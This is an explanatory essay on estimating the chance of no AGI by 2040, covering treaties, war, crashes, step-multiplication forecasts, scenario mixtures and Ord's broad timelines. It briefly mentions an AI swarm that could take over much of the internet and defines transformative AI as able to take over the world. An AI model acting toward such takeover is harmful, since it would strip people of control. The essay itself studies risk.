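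A single successful secret project anywhere would also make the 2040 claim false, even if the public never heard of it. Suppose there is a 25% chance that countries sign a ban on AGI in time and an 80% chance that no secret project succeeds. The chance that a treaty prevents AGI before 2041 is then between 9% and 15%. Both inputs are guesses, and 25% seems high while the American government opposes slowing down. If the chance of signing is 10%, the result is 3% to 6%.

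### War, a crash or an accident

A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips there and replacement plants would take four to five years to build. Existing data centres would keep running, and researchers could keep improving algorithms. At present, algorithms improve 3x a year and compute grows 4x a year. If new chips stopped arriving for five years and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, companies would make about as much progress in those five years as they now make in 2.2, a delay of slightly less than three years. The delay would be over four years if a shortage of chips for experiments slowed algorithmic progress to a third of its pace. War can also speed technology up, as the Second World War did for nuclear weapons and radar, and a government at war might spend far more on AI.

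A financial crash is easier to imagine because, as Mother Jones notes, the money behind recent gains may not keep coming. AI has lost its funding twice before, in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, and each "AI winter" lasted roughly six years. A crash in 2029 followed by a winter of that length would end in 2035. Progress would probably not stop completely, because others could buy bankrupt companies' chips cheaply. After the internet bubble burst in 2000, the Nasdaq took fifteen years to regain its peak, but people kept using and improving the internet.

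An accident could cause the longest interruption if it turned the public against AI. American regulators approved no new nuclear reactors between 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, and 2012. The accident wasn't the only cause, since orders were already falling, and other countries kept building reactors. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and led to pauses that lasted weeks. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. After a disaster of that size, a treaty that looks unrealistic today might quickly become popular.

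### Adding interruptions to a forecast

Let p be the chance of no AGI by the end of 2040 if nothing interrupts development. Let s be the chance that, where AGI would otherwise have arrived, an interruption holds it off until then. AGI arrives in time only if development would have succeeded and no interruption stops it, so

chance of no AGI by the end of 2040 = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − s)

With p = 20% and s = 10%, this is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. The guesses about treaties above, with a few percentage points added for accidents and crashes, suggest that s is between about 5% and 20%.

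| Chance without an interruption (p) | s = 5% | s = 10% | s = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 19% | 28% |
| 20% | 24% | 28% | 36% |
| 40% | 43% | 46% | 52% |
| 60% | 62% | 64% | 68% |

Allowing for interruptions changes short-timeline forecasts the most, because they put the most probability on AGI by 2040. A forecaster who is 90% sure of AGI by 2040 if nobody interferes should still accept the weak version of the claim if s, the chance of a lasting interruption, is above about 11%. Interruptions add little support for the strong version, since raising the chance of no AGI by 2040 from 40% to 90% would take an 83% chance of a lasting interruption.

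The formula suits only forecasts that assume no interruptions. The Forecasting Research Institute did not ask its panel to assume this, so the panel's members may already have allowed for treaties and wars, and applying the formula to their figures could count these twice.

Most interruptions would end before 2040. If AGI arrives two years later than it otherwise would, the chance of no AGI by 2040 rises by exactly the chance that it would have arrived in 2039 or 2040. That chance is very small for someone whose median is 2028 and much larger for someone whose median is 2038. The table uses a constant annual chance of AGI, which drops to zero during the delay.

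| Median without a delay | No delay | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 4% | 25% |
| End of 2032 | 20% | 22% | 25% | 35% | 63% |
| End of 2038 | 45% | 47% | 50% | 59% | 79% |

Each figure is the chance of no AGI by the end of 2040. The extra year or two that Amodei wants could matter a lot for safety, but it adds less than one percentage point to the first row and about five to the last. Even with a 2038 median, the strong version would require a delay lasting about twelve of the fourteen years.

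A pause may also delay AGI by less than its own length. Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2040*, acknowledges that AI research would go faster if the deal collapsed while the new data centres were still standing. A five-year pause followed by two years of unusually rapid catching up might therefore delay AGI by only three or four years.

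## Combining the evidence into a probability for 2040

The main estimates so far of the chance of no AGI by the end of 2040 range from about a third to 94%. They rely partly on the same evidence, so a simple average would double-count it. To get one number, a forecaster can instead list the steps that AGI requires and multiply their probabilities, or describe several ways the next fourteen years could go and give each a weight.

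### Ten steps and a 0.4% chance

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied probabilities in their 2023 entry to Open Philanthropy's contest. They estimated the chance that AI and robots will be doing nearly all valuable work by 2043 for under $25 an hour, including the computing, the robot and a share of the training cost. That limit is generous, since about 90% of the world's workers earn less.

Each probability below assumes that all the steps above it have succeeded.

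| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running AGI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry massively expands chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't delay it past 2043 | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause such a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
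| Wars don't | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions don't | 95% | 0.4% |

"Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely" considers four problems that researchers had worked on for years: walking, driving, reading medical scans and simulating a worm with 302 neurons. Each had looked promising early on, but none had produced what its backers expected. The paper concludes that something basic is missing, but still gives a 60% chance that researchers will invent the algorithms for AGI by 2043, because they invented the transformer within a decade of starting to train neural networks on graphics chips.

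The 40% for learning reflects how long practice takes. A person needs 20 to 30 years to become a chemist or a lawyer, mostly by trial and error. An AI chef perfecting a soufflé recipe can't get through a hundred attempts any faster by thinking faster. If AI could learn only this way and arrived shortly before 2043, it would not become a trained chemist or lawyer until about 2073. For AI to learn such jobs by 2043, developers would need realistic simulations, vast records of people at work, or many copies of an AI that practise in parallel and share what they learn.

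The running cost lowers the product the most. Erdil and Cotra both put the brain at about 10^15 operations a second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply that by about 1,000, because in one study it took an artificial network of roughly 1,000 units to reproduce a single brain cell. They multiply again by about 100, because a cell either fires or doesn't about 100 times a second, and Cotra counted only the times it fires. That gives 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. A leading chip of 2023 delivered perhaps 10^15 useful operations a second and cost about $2.50 an hour, so AGI as computationally demanding as a brain would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour.

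Costs therefore had to fall by a factor of about 100,000. They expected better chips to supply a factor of 10 to 100, and the rest could come only from AI that needs far less computation than a brain. Since nobody knew how much AGI needs, they spread their probability evenly over ten bands, from 100,000 times less than a brain to 100,000 times more. Combining this with their forecast for chips gives a probability of 15.6%, which they round to 16%. Several combinations of chip cost and computation come to exactly $25 an hour, and they count these as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the 16% to about 25%.

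The last five steps together leave only a 38% chance that nothing delays AGI past the deadline. For example, they gave a 40% chance of a severe war, most likely over Taiwan, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI for long enough, for a combined risk of 30%. The total 62% chance of a delay is several times the 5% to 20% suggested in the previous section for a lasting interruption. The event they forecast is easier to delay because it requires chip plants to build enough chips for the whole economy. They also expected AGI, if it came by 2043, to come near the end of the period, when even a short delay would miss the deadline. They advise anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years to lower these risk estimates substantially.

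### Why such products come out too low

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Such probabilities are hard to estimate, because success in one step is usually evidence about all the others.

Suppose ten steps each have a 75% chance of succeeding. If they are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 5.6%. Now suppose AI progress in general is equally likely to be fast, giving each step a 95% chance, or slow, giving each a 55% chance. Each step still has a 75% chance overall, but the chance that all ten succeed is 30%. If the first nine succeed, progress is almost certainly fast, and the tenth has about a 95% chance.

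Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warn of this mistake themselves, citing a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver. He put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2% by dividing the race into six stages and giving Trump an even chance at each. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chance of surviving the sixth is better than even.

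The list of steps can also leave out other ways of reaching the goal. The paper's most detailed critic compared its method to assuming that the total of five random quantities can be above average only if all five are. If each has an even chance of being above average, this assumption gives 1/32, or about 3%, although the total's actual chance is also even. Similarly, a very efficient algorithm could make up for mediocre chips, and very capable AI could get useful work out of clumsy robots.

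Sanders replied that the probabilities were conditional, and the paper lets better software make up for weak chips within the cost step. The critic answered that conditioning doesn't solve the problem for something like a war, which makes AGI harder without making it impossible. Sanders pointed out that the 70% already allows for this, because it is the chance that no war delays AGI past 2043, and many wars wouldn't. The critic then objected that many considerations besides war move the date, and that a fair list would include those that bring it forward. Another reader guessed that a war over Taiwan had about a 20% chance of making AGI by 2043 more likely, for instance through government spending, but in the table a war can only lower the probability.

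Hedging at every step adds to the problem. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders try to avoid extreme confidence unless something like a law of physics justifies it, which is sensible for a single forecast. But ten steps at 95% each multiply to 60%. If a forecaster splits each step in two and again allows no more than 95% for each, the product drops to 36% only because there are more steps.

They deny making these errors, saying that their steps don't assume any particular kind of AI and that their 46% for chips and power is much higher than they would give without assuming that AGI algorithms exist. They also run the same method for 2100 and get 41%. That shows the method can produce high numbers when the deadline is distant, but not that the 2043 probabilities are properly conditional. One reader noticed that the 0.5% annual risk of a depression comes from two centuries of history, although the step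 assumes a world in which cheap AI is about to do nearly all human work.

Businesses often multiply the probabilities of successive steps, for example to estimate how many website visitors will become customers, and the results are fairly good. But a business can measure how many visitors complete each step, whereas nobody can measure the probability of any step to AGI.

Sanders and his main critic agreed that their biggest disagreement was over how much AI would speed up its own development. The paper argues from history that the effect would be modest. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine coal for steam engines, and computers help engineers design better computers, yet neither caused runaway growth. Sanders added that a shortage of clever people wasn't holding AI back, since companies could hire many more and chose not to. OpenAI had about 400 staff at the time. If AI did half their work,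 the company would have the equivalent of 800, which he didn't expect to transform the field.

METR's finding that Anthropic probably doubled its pace is evidence against that expectation, to the extent that AI caused the doubling. By Cotra's arithmetic, doubling the pace takes far more than doubling the labour. The finding is also a reason to treat the steps as more dependent on one another, since AI that speeds up research would improve algorithms, training methods and running costs together.

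### What has changed since 2023

The algorithm step now looks more likely to succeed. Reasoning training has arrived since the paper appeared, AI has reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers. But two of the paper's doubts remain, because hospitals still employ plenty of radiologists and AI systems still can't learn continuously, a limitation of GPT models that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed in 2023.

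The learning step has changed less. Practising in parallel has worked very well on problems whose answers can be checked, as the paper's critics predicted, but the soufflé argument still applies to jobs where each result takes years to appear.

Running cost has changed most. In 2023 the paper estimated that a system making about a thousand GPT-4 calls a second could easily cost more than $100,000 an hour. The Remote Labor Index gives a rough figure for 2026. Fable 5 cost at most about $950 for each freelance project it completed acceptably. The average project had taken a person 28.9 hours, so the AI's work cost at most about $33 for each hour of human work it replaced. At the paper's 2023 chip price, $33 buys about 13 chips for an hour, or roughly 10^16 operations a second. That is within or close to the cheapest of the paper's ten bands, which the paper gave a 10% chance.

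This figure covers only the kinds of work that AI can already do, so it is not the price of AGI. The remaining work may need much more computation, as Erdil argues. But Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls at least ninefold a year, so the cost of computation is unlikely to be a permanent obstacle. The paper projected that hardware would improve by about 27% a year and gave no estimate for software.

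Money is also less scarce than they expected. In 2023 they took Anthropic's valuation of about $4 billion as a sign that well-informed investors did not expect AGI soon, because a company with a real chance of building it should be worth trillions. By September 2026 Anthropic was earning about sixteen times that valuation a year. Nobody has spent $1 trillion on one model, which they thought impossible by 2030, but the industry's total capital spending is approaching that figure this year.

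In the next table, the inputs change one group at a time. The new values of 80% for algorithms, 60% for learning and 60% for running cost are illustrative.

| Inputs | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| The paper's ten steps | 0.4% |
| Running cost raised to 60% | 1.5% |
| Algorithms and learning raised as well | 3% |
| Same, without the cost, robot and chip steps | 18% |
| Same, with one 10% risk of a lasting interruption in place of the five delay steps | 43% |

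The third row shows that the paper's conclusion survives large changes to the software steps as long as its definition stays, because cheap robots and an enormous expansion of chip production by 2043 would still be hard to achieve. The fourth and fifth rows drop the requirements that aren't part of AGI as defined here. The fifth leaves a 57% chance of no AGI by 2043, and somewhat more by 2040, which is close to the middle version of the claim. Keeping the paper's own 60% and 40% for software raises the 2043 figure to 78%, still well short of the strong version. Both figures probably overstate the case for no AGI, because they come from the same kind of multiplication.

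### Mixing scenarios

The problem of dependence becomes smaller if a forecaster describes whole futures in which the steps succeed or fail together. The chance of no AGI by the end of 2040 is then the average of its chance in each scenario, weighted by how likely the scenario is:

P(no AGI by 2040) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Here each w is the weight of a scenario, the weights add up to 100%, and each p is the chance of no AGI by 2040 if that scenario is true. The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast.

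| Scenario | Weight | Chance of no AGI by end of 2040 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback: AI research feeds on itself | 40% | 5% | 2 points |
| Slowdown: trends hold until money, chips and power grow more slowly | 35% | 30% | 10.5 points |
| Resistance: other work resists automation | 25% | 75% | 18.75 points |
| Total | 100% | | 31% |

The chances in the third column come from earlier sections. The runaway-loop calculation used 10%, to allow for AI that masters research but not other work. The resistance scenario now covers that possibility, so 5% is enough. The 30% is close to the result of a 15% annual chance of AGI that drops to 4% after 2031. The 75% is near the top of the range based on how long researchers might need to find a new method, so it favors a late arrival.

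The weights matter more than the other inputs. Moving 10 points of weight from the feedback scenario to the resistance scenario raises the total by 7 points, while raising the 75% to 85% adds 2.5 points. These are the totals for several sets of weights, with and without a 10% chance that a treaty, war or crash delays AGI past 2040.

| Weights (feedback / slowdown / resistance) | No AGI by end of 2040 | With a 10% chance of a lasting interruption |
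|---|---|---|
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 17% | 25% |
| 40 / 35 / 25 | 31% | 38% |
| 15 / 35 / 50 | 49% | 54% |
| 0 / 0 / 100 | 75% | 78% |

Someone who is certain that other work will resist automation still gets only a 75% chance of no AGI by 2040. To reach 90%, that person needs another reason to put the annual chance of AGI in the resistance scenario at about 0.75% over the fourteen years, rather than about 2%. That might follow if AGI needed several separate breakthroughs and existing AI could do little to help find them. The person would also have to rule out the feedback scenario almost completely. If it has a weight of 10%, the chance of no AGI in all the other futures must be above 99% for the total to reach 90%.

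A forecaster who splits all the weight between the feedback and slowdown scenarios, and gives none to resistance, still has a probability of no AGI by 2040 above 10% unless feedback gets more than 80% of the weight.

One danger of a mixture is letting the number of scenarios decide the weights. In an appendix, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 20 ways transformative AGI might fail to arrive and 2 ways it might arrive, and note that counting them equally gives a 9% chance of arrival. They admit that someone who listed 2 failures and 20 successes would get 91%. A long list of possible obstacles is therefore not evidence of delay unless there is reason to think each one likely.

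The scenarios also must not overlap. If AI research accelerates itself while hospital work resists automation, the forecaster has to decide in advance which scenario that future belongs to. The example assigns it to resistance. Three scenarios can't cover every possibility, either. The example omits a future in which cheap AI improves steadily for fourteen years without a slowdown, and including it would lower the total.

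A mixture also shows how the forecast should change as years pass without AGI. Suppose the annual chance of AGI is constant within each scenario, at about 19% for feedback, 8% for slowdown and 2% for resistance. The 40/35/25 mixture then gives a 65% chance of no AGI by the end of 2030. If AGI has not arrived by then, the weight on the feedback scenario drops from 40% to 26%, and the chance of reaching the end of 2040 without AGI rises from 31% to 48%.

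Under the same assumptions, the median arrival date is near the end of 2033, with a 10% chance that AGI arrives within a year and a 10% chance that it arrives after about 2074. None of the three scenarios is unusual, but combining them spreads the likely dates over almost half a century.

### Ord's case for a wide distribution

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord forecasts transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI powerful enough to take over the world if it wanted to and to double the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038. He gives an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now, and about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years. He argues that nearly everyone should hold a distribution this wide.

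His main reason is that well-informed people still disagree. A forecaster who holds a narrow range of dates has to think it very unlikely that any of the others understands the question better, even though they come from different fields and know things that no one person can fully judge.

Ord adds that experts' forecasts are more spread out than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave a probability distribution for when AI will match top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of such AI existing by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord divides this distribution by American presidential terms and gets 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later.

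Those figures put 24% of the probability after the start of 2037 and about 10% after 2050, so a straight line between them gives roughly a 20% chance of no such AI by the end of 2040. Even this short timeline therefore supported the weak version of the claim. It predates the November forecast in which Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance of such AI before 2028. Ord's own median of 2038 implies a little under a 50% chance of none by the end of 2040, close to the middle version, though he was forecasting a different event from AGI.

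Disagreement among experts is a good reason to widen a forecast only if they are forecasting the same event, and the dates Erdil and Kokotajlo usually give are for different events. For a fairer comparison, Ord uses forecasts from 2023, when Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all gave dates for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their probability curves had the same shape, stretched over different lengths of time, and overlapped a lot. He thinks a simple mixture of the three would be a decent forecast. By the time he wrote, Kokotajlo's curve had moved later and Erdil's earlier, as one would expect if each had been too sure.

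Ord argues that expert uncertainty doesn't entitle a minister to pick the most convenient date in the range. He compares a minister who does this to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that a nearby volcano will erupt next year. He also argues against waiting for certainty, because by the time everyone agrees on the date, it will be too late to prepare carefully. He wants governments, universities and charities to prepare more for early AI than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least ready if AI comes early.

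He thinks people who already work on AI safety may be making the opposite mistake of neglecting later dates. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, there will have been two more presidential elections, other companies may lead the field, and China may have its own advanced chip industry. By then, plans that depend closely on today's politicians and companies would be out of date, and slow projects, such as founding a research field or training students, would have had time to produce results.

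Ord's example is a book that takes about five years to have much influence. With a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value, so it is worth writing if it is at least 1.25 times as useful as the best quick alternative. The 40/35/25 mixture gives a 59% chance of no AGI within five years, which raises that threshold to about 1.7 times. Ord also allows for safety work being more neglected now than it will be later, which favours quick projects. Even so, he guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time.

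Some readers accepted the wide distribution but rejected the advice. One gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, but thought most people should still plan for early dates. This reader argued that early arrival would be more dangerous, that specific plans are easier to make for a world much like the present one, and that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if they turn out long, whereas planning for late dates helps less if AI comes early. This argument is about how much good a person can do in each future, so it could be right whatever the chance of no AGI by 2040.

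Another reader objected that Ord's milestones are too vague. People could argue for years about whether an AI was able to take over the world. Ord answered that if he forecast a precise milestone, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs, he would have to work out how hard the last 1% is and whether people would keep some jobs for legal or personal reasons, when he wants to know how much time remains to make AI safe. His definition suits that purpose, but it makes his forecast harder to score, because nobody will be able to say exactly how early or late 2038 was.

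Readers also asked how to explain a wide distribution to people who don't think in probabilities. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI of this kind before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Another suggestion was to give the dates by which the chance reaches 25%, 50% and 75%. Either is better than a single year, which most listeners take as a promise. *AI 2027* presented its scenario as one plausible early case, but Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole subject when 2027 ends without those events.

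### Checking anyone's number for 2040

A reader who meets a new probability for "no AGI by 2040" can check five things before giving it any weight:

- The forecaster says what counts as AGI, including whether it covers physical work, what it may cost, and whether anyone has to be using it. Without that, 0.4% and 43% can both be right.
- The forecaster states the conditions. A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown needs an adjustment before it can be compared with one that doesn't.
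- The evidence has a date. A forecast from 2023 rests on running costs that have since fallen enormously, and one from August 2026 predates METR's report on Anthropic.
- Each piece of evidence counts once, even if several people cite it.
- The forecaster has said in advance which observations would change the number, and by how much.

Double counting is easy to miss when many forecasters agree. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders borrow an example from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which ten advisers each tell a president that a raid has a 70% chance of success. If all ten have read the same report, the president should also put the chance at 70%. If they rely on different sources, such as satellite photographs, intercepted messages and a spy, the president should be much more confident. Starting from even odds, two fully independent advisers at 70% justify about 84%.

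Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use this to argue that a reader of several contest essays should become more confident. This argument holds only if the essays draw on different evidence. People who forecast AGI mostly study the same benchmarks, the same few companies and one another's arguments, so ten forecasts that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

A forecaster can use the Remote Labor Index to name an observation in advance. Suppose a forecaster with the 40/35/25 mixture asks whether any system will complete more than half of the index's projects acceptably by the end of 2027. The forecaster guesses that the chance that none will is 10% in the feedback scenario, 30% in the slowdown scenario and 70% in the resistance scenario. The overall chance that none will is then 32%.

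If AI fails to reach half, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the resistance scenario from 25% to 55%, and the chance of no AGI by 2040 rises from 31% to about 51%. If AI succeeds, the weight of the resistance scenario falls to 11% and the chance of no AGI to about 22%. Weighted by how likely each result is, the two new figures must average to 31%, so a forecaster who expects to lower the number whatever happens in 2027 should lower it now. The calculation leaves out the evidence from another year without AGI.
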